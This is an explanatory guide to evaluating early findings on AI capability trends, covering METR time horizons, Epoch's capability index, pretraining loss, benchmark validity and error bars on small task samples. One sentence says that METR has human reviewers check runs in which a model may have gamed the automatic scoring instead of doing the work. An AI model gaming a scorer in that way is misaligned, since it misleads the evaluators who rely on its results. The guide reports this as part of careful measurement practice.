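# How to judge a single early finding about AI capability trends before acting on it

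## What a finding about AI capability trends is and how it is produced

A capability-trend finding is a research result about the level of performance AI systems have reached, how fast they are improving, or how that rate has changed. On 5 November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the AI developer Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A day later, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration led to superintelligence within a year. By 9 November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR report had led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner.

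### Five kinds of claim

That exchange mixed different kinds of claims. The simplest is a claim about a level, which concerns one system at one moment, so measuring one model is enough to support it. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* starts with such a claim, METR's figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for the "50% time horizon" of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. This means roughly that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long.

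Estimating a rate of progress requires several models and their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A trend break is a date when the rate changes. Identifying one requires enough models before and after that date to fit a line to each period, and a reason to prefer two lines to one. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI put a break in April 2024, after which the best score on its capabilities index grew 90% faster.

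A finding may also suggest a cause for the trend. Epoch AI observed that the break it found roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers also began to spend more computing power on each answer in the same few months, so the favoured cause could be wrong even if the break is real.

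A forecast extends a measured trend into the future and assumes that the trend will hold, so it can be wrong even if every measurement behind it was right. Kwa and colleagues, for example, extended their trend and forecast that models would become able to do a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

In the November 2026 case, METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The forecast of superintelligence within a year was Cotra's. Someone could consistently accept METR's estimate of the pace, doubt its explanation of the cause, and reject Cotra's forecast.

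### From tasks to a time horizon

Most capability findings begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Rein, one of METR's researchers, told AXRP that a single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring progress over long periods because its tasks tend to be of similar difficulty. Models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, and then a harder benchmark is needed. Comparing 2017 with 2025 therefore meant comparing two different tests by intuition. METR addressed this by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time they take people.

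Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes just under an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that does well on one task in a family tends to do well on the others. To keep large families from dominating, the team weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine crosswords count as three tasks.

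METR measured the length of tasks by timing people. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, did the longer tasks, and METR's own staff did the very short ones. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's reference time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, because one slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. For attempts of 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length.

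Each model then attempts the tasks inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, the team ran each model about eight times on each task. An automatic scorer marked every run. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human level, so partial progress usually counted as failure. METR later used six runs per task, according to its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and had human reviewers check any run in which the model may have gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

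Passes and failures, set against human times, trace out a curve that starts high for tasks of a few seconds and sinks as the tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues fit that curve separately for each model:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the probability that the model completes a given task, t is the task's human reference time, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the observed runs.

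Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two figures determine the slope, β. For σ to return 0.8, its input must be ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. The difference ln 59 − ln 15 is about 1.37, so β is very nearly 1. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. On a four-hour task the odds are 59 to 240, a probability of about 20%. On an eight-hour task the probability is about 11%.

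The horizon measures how difficult a task is in human time, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate across tasks also does not mean a 50% chance on each one. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

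To estimate the growth rate, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each of the 13 models' horizons against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. Other curves are possible, and choosing among them is part of the analysis. The fitted line's slope gives a doubling time of 212 days, or growth of about 3.3 times a year.

The forecast extends the same trend line. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, that is 4.3 years, which gives a date in the middle of 2029, inside the published range. Models have since improved faster than that. At the forecast pace, the horizon would have been about two and a half hours in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of nearly five hours.

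### Saturation, and two measures that avoid it

A benchmark is saturated when models solve most of its tasks, so that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The highest possible score can be well below 100% if some of the tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43% across the first three tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so even a flawless model could score only 57% on those tiers.

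Time horizons become hard to measure once a model passes nearly all of the longest tasks, because its success curve then crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and a handful of results determine where. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Its next major update, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks estimated to take people far longer and others that were more open-ended, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

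The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the idea in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models are tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks, and a statistical fit uses the overlaps to infer both each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, without using human times. The formula is expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on the shallower one and 25% on the steeper, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150,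 so only differences between models are meaningful, and any model's score may shift slightly when new data are added to the fit. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. METR's time horizons are among the 59, so the two measures are not entirely independent.

Pretraining loss can be measured without giving the model any tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text piece by piece, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better: a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one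 that gave it a quarter would have 1.39. Jared Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds later. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because developers cut text into pieces differently and train on different data, both of which affect the number, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Labs rarely publish such figures. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's on 22 November 2026, and two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from them that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

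### What a confidence interval covers

If METR had written a different 170 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time would have been somewhat different. A confidence interval estimates how much a result could vary through this kind of chance. Kwa and colleagues computed theirs with the bootstrap, a resampling method. A computer draws a new set of task families at random from the real ones, repeating some and leaving out others. It resamples the tasks within each family and the runs of each task in the same way, then recalculates the doubling time. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval, which is 171 to 249 days here.

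Resampling cannot reveal a flaw that every round shares. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone doing the same work in their own job would. If everyone took three times too long, the horizons in every round would be three times too long, and the interval would not reflect the error.

Epoch AI instead publishes a 90% credible interval for each model's ECI, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model behind it is right. The same limit applies, because the interval does not test whether the statistical model is right.

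### What makes a finding early-stage

A finding is early-stage when little evidence supports it beyond the work that produced it. Typically, one team obtained the result from few observations and has just released it. Nobody outside the team has checked it, and the team is still revising its methods. These traits are matters of degree, and an early-stage finding need not have all of them.

METR's first attempt at a trend shows how much a few observations can matter. Before the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues had data on nine models from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, these gave a doubling time of about six months, while the 2024 models alone gave about three. The team concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so it wrote a set of tasks that take only seconds in order to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. The OpenAI loss figures are at a comparable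 stage, since they cover 13 models from one company, measured on one set of text from that company's own code.

How well outsiders can check a finding depends partly on what the researchers can release. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizons, so anyone can redo the fit. It could not do the same for its report on Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

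Methods can keep changing long after a first release. METR has replaced its original task suite with a larger one, and on 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had affected its published measurements. The mistake was in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values.

The label "early-stage" describes how much support a finding has gathered, and doesn't mean the finding is false or even unlikely. Different parts of one chart can be early-stage to different degrees. For example, outsiders have been able to examine the time horizon method since March 2025, but a bend in the line that depends on the last three or four models is new each time it appears.

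## What exactly is claimed, and for which tasks

Checking a finding requires knowing what it claims, and the version that reaches most readers is rarely exact enough. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) appeared two days after METR's update of 20 November 2026 and described it for a general audience. The full headline adds that AI still fails "the judgment test", so it is more careful than most. But nobody could test its first half as written, because it gives no success rate and "human work" covers plumbing and diplomacy as well as programming.

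### Rewriting a headline as a claim

A checkable claim about capability specifies the quantity measured, the tasks, the models, the test conditions, the period and the comparison. METR's descriptions of its usual method provide most of the details missing from Faisal's headline.

| Part of the claim | Headline | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "can finish" | a 50% time horizon, so success about half the time |
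| Tasks | "human work" | self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score |
| Models | "AI" | a few leading public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Test conditions | none | a scaffold with tools, a cap on running time and text, several runs per task |
| Period | "now" | models available by November 2026 |
| Comparison | "a week's worth" | the time a skilled person new to the project would need, about 40 hours |

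The claim is that the best public models METR had tried by November 2026 succeed about half the time on self-contained, mostly software tasks that a program can score and that would take a skilled newcomer about a working week. That result is still striking, and a second team could contradict it, for instance by running the same models on similar tasks and finding that their success rate drops to half on tasks that take only a day.

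The "week" that a task "would take" a person is partly an estimate. When METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The same goes for the still longer tasks in the November update. If those estimates are too high, so is the horizon.

Faisal also reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal and Newsroom America both gave the earlier pace as a doubling roughly every four months, so 3.6 months looks like a continuation of the trend. But in its 2025 paper, METR gave seven months as the main figure, for the whole period since 2019, and four months as a possible faster pace for 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, four months means eightfold, and seven months a little over threefold. One writer can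 say that the trend is holding and another that the pace has nearly doubled, and both can be right, so a claim about growth needs to name the earlier period it is measured against.

### A score as an observation

Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data could not support the attempt. The result was an audit, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, of 62 AI systems and 12 versions of benchmarks, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. It starts from the idea that a score is not a property of a model, the way mass is a property of a stone. A score is an observation that a model, a test and a procedure produce together on a given date. With f for the function that Costa writes as h, the notation is:

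Y = f(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score, and θ is the ability of model m at date t, which nobody can observe directly and which may be several abilities. The function f, specific to version v of benchmark b, turns ability into a score. The other letters stand for the prompting method or scaffold (p), the computing budget for answering (r), the judge or scoring procedure (j) and noise (ε). The equation works as a checklist of everything that can move a score, and Costa does not fit it to data.

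If a new model scores ten points more than the old one, that is evidence of greater ability only if the benchmark version, scaffold, budget and judge stayed the same, or if someone knows how much each change contributed. These conditions often change. METR, for example, tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks the scaffold that suits it, to find out what the model can do with good support. This is reasonable, but it means the trend line tracks models together with their scaffolds, so some of the growth may come from better scaffolds.

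Costa turns the notation into five questions to ask before fitting any trend:

1. Does the claim state which ability it concerns, and which population it covers?
2. Have researchers observed both the predictor and the outcome on enough of the same systems? Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 of the 62 systems and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Any curve of horizon against training compute in that record rests on those seven.
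3. Has anyone linked the old and new versions of the benchmark, or did the analyst simply join the two series end to end?
4. Does the record include the protocol and the resources behind each score?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for who produced the data, and for how much of it comes from one source? In Costa's record, METR's time horizon programme supplied nearly three quarters of the substantive measurements.

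The version of a test suite can affect the measured growth rate. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its suite. When the version 1.1 horizons were plotted against the version 1.0 horizons on logarithmic scales, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount and left the growth rate unchanged. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Someone who compared a growth rate from version 1.0 with a later one from version 1.1 could therefore mistake the change of version for an acceleration. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers only seven models and the interval nearly reaches 1.

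According to Costa, a dated forecast also needs an exact target, an axis along which progress runs (such as time or training compute), and a rule for deciding when a model has crossed the threshold. "AI will do a month's work by 2028" lacks an exact target and a threshold rule, because it does not specify which month-long tasks count or how many of them a model has to complete.

### What a time horizon does not mean

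Misreadings of METR's chart became common enough that one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote a note on its limitations in January 2026. The first item in METR's note is that a horizon is an amount of serial human labor, not the time an AI can work alone.

"Serial" excludes work that people could split up. By METR's definition, solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each step depends on what the earlier repairs revealed. A report that an AI "worked for three days" or "processed a year's worth of documents" therefore reveals little about the AI's horizon.

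Another mistake is to assume that a task within a model's time horizon is worth delegating. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and a model succeeds at it half the time. If writing the instructions and checking the result takes two hours, and the person redoes the work after a failure, delegating takes 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours on average, a quarter less than doing the task directly. If the instructions and checking take five hours, the average rises to nine, and delegating is slower. If nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, the wrong half of the results get used too. According to the METR note, some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

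The success curve can be used to estimate how long the tasks are on which a model reaches 98%, but the estimate deserves little trust. A 98% success rate means odds of 49 to 1. At a slope of 1, the odds are the horizon divided by the task's length, so a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 98% on tasks of up to 49 minutes. METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot match the top and the bottom of the data separately, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with faults in fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

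Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, either. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer. Working out how much a given horizon speeds up research requires data that benchmarks don't contain, such as screen recordings that show how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

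The people METR times are new to each project, so someone who has worked on the same code for three years might do a "two-hour" task in twenty minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work. This is the first reason METR gives for why such a horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

The meaning of a time horizon becomes unclear when the horizon is very long. Most human projects that last months involve other people, while every task in METR's original suite is self-contained. In its note, METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. It concludes that there is no right answer, because the suite has no tasks with repeated human interaction. Extending the chart's trend line to three years therefore doesn't establish what work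 a model could do.

### Whether length measures difficulty

METR's procedure assumes that the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Whether that is true is a question of construct validity, which means whether a score measures the ability it is taken to measure. A reading comprehension test with long, confusing instructions, for example, may partly measure patience. If human time were unrelated to difficulty for models, METR's procedure would still produce a horizon for every model, but the horizons would be meaningless.

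The best evidence on how far the assumption holds is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). The researchers chose nine existing benchmarks for which they could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading models already had public scores. They then fitted the same kind of success curve as before, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and ran almost no new experiments.

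When they had results for single tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, they could estimate both the horizon and the slope. When they had only one overall percentage for each model, they used the average slope from METR's own suite and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. On METR's suite, where they could compare the two methods, the second usually came within 25% of the first, but it can be far off when a model's horizon lies well outside the range of task lengths in a benchmark.

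The slope is also a check on validity, because a very shallow slope means that task length hardly affects success. On METR's suite, each doubling of task length cut a model's odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. The researchers set a minimum factor of 1.28 and excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models fell below it.

Questions about videos failed the check, so a "one-hour video horizon" would be meaningless. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. Long videos might just contain more irrelevant footage, so the team also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions for which someone had marked the relevant segments. Success fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of those segments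 doubled, and the interval included zero. A question may require two or three facts whether the video lasts a minute or an hour, so a longer video doesn't add more steps where the model can make a mistake.

A stranger case is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should reflect the hours an engineer needs, yet the success rate of OpenAI's model o1 had no significant correlation with price. The January note still had no explanation for this. Failures like this can occur even in software, where the time horizon otherwise works best.

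Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provide diagnostic plots for checking the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, and recommend reading any time horizon alongside them. In their reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks, human time was a weak predictor of difficulty for AI among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. For claims about "reasoning" or "autonomy", Costa recommends a broader routine of defining the ability beforehand, checking whether different tests of it agree, and reading through failures to see what caused them.

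### The same models on other kinds of task

Most of the benchmarks that passed the check showed a trend similar to the original result. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was near the middle of both ranges, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. This is good evidence that the original result was not a quirk of one set of tasks.

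When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen or working through web pages, their horizons grew at similar rates but were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a doubling time of four months, that gap is a delay of 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap, since for one of these benchmarks, its creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But models also did badly on a benchmark that gave them the text of web pages, where aiming a mouse matters less.

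Driving was the exception in growth rate. The researchers analyzed data on Tesla's self-driving system by a different method and found a doubling time of about 20 months. A quantity growing at that rate increases by about half in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The researchers found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but "exponential" covers both rates.

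The study's weak point is its estimates of how long tasks take people. For one mathematics contest, a researcher worked out how long test-takers ought to spend on each question. For another benchmark, the same researcher timed his own attempts. The computer-use times came from the lengths of demonstrations, which the team increased by 38% to allow for people's failures. METR calls any single benchmark's result fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern. All the benchmarks came from fields where AI was already reasonably good. They hardly cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

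Variation can be just as large within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's own AI research and where their performance remained uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Their odds of success were about eleven times as high on the checks. If both kinds of task took people equally long, and success declined with length as it does on METR's suite, the agents' horizon for checking training runs would be about 16 times their horizon for inference code. The 46% averages very different kinds of work, so a manager who used it to predict success on either of these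 tasks would be badly wrong.

### Work that needs judgment

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on longer tasks and on tasks that a program can't score. How models do on the second kind matters most to anyone worried about AI automating AI research. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

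These results cover two kinds of task, and METR's staff judged the first by their own standards, so they do not show that models lack judgment in general. They do limit what can be concluded from the week-long horizon. The same models that succeed at week-long programming tasks about half the time produced nothing of value when asked to invent a useful evaluation. Inventing evaluations is part of METR's daily work, and it resembles the open-ended choices AI researchers make when deciding what to try next. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised by the shortfall on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

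### Why gradable tasks may flatter models

The way developers train models plausibly explains the pattern. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely in future. After many thousands of rounds, the model becomes very good at tasks of this form. The method needs a program that can check for success, such as one that runs tests on code or compares a mathematics answer with the known one. There is no such program for choosing a research direction, because people disagree about what counts as success and the evidence may take a year to arrive.

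Benchmark designers like automatic scoring too, because it is cheap and consistent. As a result, the tasks easiest to put into a benchmark are also the easiest for developers to train on. Training on tasks that resemble the test is enough to raise scores, even if nobody cheats or leaks the questions. According to the METR note, building gradable tasks that do not overestimate real performance at all would essentially require building more realistic training environments than the AI labs have, which is hard.

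Other features of benchmarks have the same effect. Designers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, which selects for areas where progress is likely. The instructions are complete, whereas in an office half the work may be finding out what the client wants. In the 2025 paper, models did worse on "messier" tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer, and in later work METR found that performance dropped substantially when it scored results holistically instead of by algorithm.

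### Whether the growth rate carries over

Benchmarks can exaggerate models' ability to do real work and still give the right doubling time. Suppose the real horizon is always a tenth of the measured one. On a logarithmic chart, dividing by ten moves the whole line down without changing its slope. The doubling time stays the same, and models reach any given horizon on real work log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings later. At four months per doubling, that is about 13 months, so forecasts based on the benchmarks would be about a year too early.

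Much of the evidence on benchmarks fits the view that growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. Computer-use horizons were far shorter than programming horizons but grew about as fast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The METR note likewise treats the long-run slope, rather than any particular model's horizon, as the most important result.

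But the argument depends on the gap staying constant, and according to the cross-domain study, nobody knows whether it does. If benchmark horizons double three times a year while the gap to real work doubles once, real horizons double only twice a year, every six months instead of every four. The gap could widen if developers put ever more effort into gradable training tasks, with less and less benefit for everything else. Even within METR's suite, only errors that affect short and long tasks alike leave the growth rate unchanged. Most of the long tasks lack measured human times, so if METR systematically misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

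Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing, using figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks would imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. If that continued, the reply about growth rates would fail for the work that matters most to AI research.

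Naam's comparison also has problems. Its benchmark horizons are converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and its growth figure covers four months at one company. The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters a great deal. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at the start of September. But OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, at least ten times as long. On METR's suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was only about four times its 80% horizon.

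If many short tasks failed for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information or a request that nobody could fulfill, the spread would be that wide. If more than a fifth of real tasks were like that, the 80% horizon would be zero for any model. Naam responds to several objections, including "impossible tasks." Such tasks could explain much of the difference in level, and they would also hold the 80% horizon down while the models improved. But they are still part of real work, and someone deciding what to delegate has to count them.

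For now, the growth rate carries over well between different kinds of automatically scored intellectual work. We don't yet know whether it carries over to work that only people can judge, and the limited data from inside companies gives some reason for doubt.

### How far a finding may be stretched

A funder might read that AI can finish a week's worth of work and wonder whether to keep paying for a six-month research project. The funder can judge how far the finding applies to that decision by answering a few questions.

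- Did the test include anything like the case at hand? If the project consists mostly of writing and debugging software, METR's tasks are reasonably close. If it consists of interviews or laboratory work, they say very little about it.
- Could a program recognize success? Where it could not, the relevant results are the zero useful evaluation designs and the weak grading of arguments, and the week-long horizon is a poor guide.
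- How much does the work depend on knowing the people, the history and the code? The more it does, the further the horizon overstates what a model can take over from an experienced employee.
- What success rate does the decision require, and what does it cost to notice a failure? A 50% horizon is informative when checking is cheap. It should not be converted into a 98% horizon by following the curve.
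- Is the case inside the measured range? A six-month project is about 26 times as long as a working week, so the answer depends on extending the curve beyond anything METR reported, to tasks whose definition is itself unsettled.
- Does human time predict difficulty in this kind of work? If longer tasks are not harder for models, a plain success rate is the better measure.
- Does the decision depend on the level or on the growth rate? To replace the researchers today, the funder needs the level to hold for this project. To plan a review in a year, it may be enough that the growth rate holds, with an allowance of a year or two for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

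## How much the sample size and error bars allow

Even a precisely worded claim may rest on very few tasks. The reported total is a poor guide to how many are informative, because most tasks in a broad suite are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. METR's version 1.1 suite had 228 tasks, but 66 of them take people 30 seconds or less. Recent models nearly always pass those, so those results barely help determine whether the newest model's horizon is five hours or ten.

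### Counting the tasks near the limit

Under the success curve that METR fits, the information a task provides about a model's time horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing the task. This product is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.02 for one it passes 98% of the time. If the curve's slope is known, about 13 of the easier tasks provide as much information as one of the harder tasks.

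The tasks to count are those where the model's success rate is between 20% and 80%. With a slope of 1, these take people between a quarter of the horizon and four times the horizon. That range is 75 minutes to 20 hours for a five-hour horizon, and three to 48 hours for a 12-hour horizon. The version 1.1 suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

During 2025, the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay, pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite took people between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. The topics of these tasks were also public, and many were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas where AI companies were already working to improve their models. The count of 14 somewhat understates the evidence, because fitting the curve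 also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, but it is a better guide to the precision of those estimates than the suite's total of 170 tasks.

### The error on a success rate

Evan Miller of Anthropic objected that AI developers were publishing benchmark scores, and declaring winners, without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For tasks scored as pass or fail, it is:

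SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Suppose a model passes 7 of 14 tasks. The standard error is √(0.25/14), or 0.134, so the interval is 50% plus or minus 26 percentage points. At the same success rate, the margin would be 18 points with 31 tasks and under 7 with 228, the precision a reader might wrongly assume from the headline total. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks because the error shrinks with the square root of n.

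These errors are easier to judge as horizons. If all 14 tasks took people four hours, a 50% success rate would mean a four-hour horizon. The top of the interval is a true success rate of 76%, or odds of about 3.2 to 1, which at a slope of 1 means a horizon of nearly 13 hours. The bottom means a horizon of an hour and a quarter. With 31 tasks, the range shrinks to roughly two to eight hours.

### Zero successes in six tasks

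METR's first published trend ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But there were only six tasks of two to four hours, and the model failed all of them, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, and the essay speculates that Anthropic had held back on training cybersecurity skills because they are dangerous.

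The standard error formula doesn't work here because with p = 0 it gives an error of zero, as if six failures proved that the model could never do such a task. It is better to find the highest true success rate at which six straight failures would still be plausible. If the rate were 46%, the chance of six failures would be 0.54⁶, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% interval. So the data are compatible with any rate from zero to about 46%.

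Chance alone could explain the zeros. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 1, the model should pass about a quarter of three-hour tasks. If it either always or never solves a given task, the chance of drawing six it can't solve is 0.75⁶, or 18%. The training explanation may still be right, but six tasks are too few to support it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the problem goes beyond scores of exactly zero. Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, each with a known true success rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did much worse.

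Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, both easy to compute. The Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 0% to 39% for zero successes in six. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely reaches 41%. The 46% above comes from the "exact" or Clopper-Pearson method, which they consider slightly too cautious.

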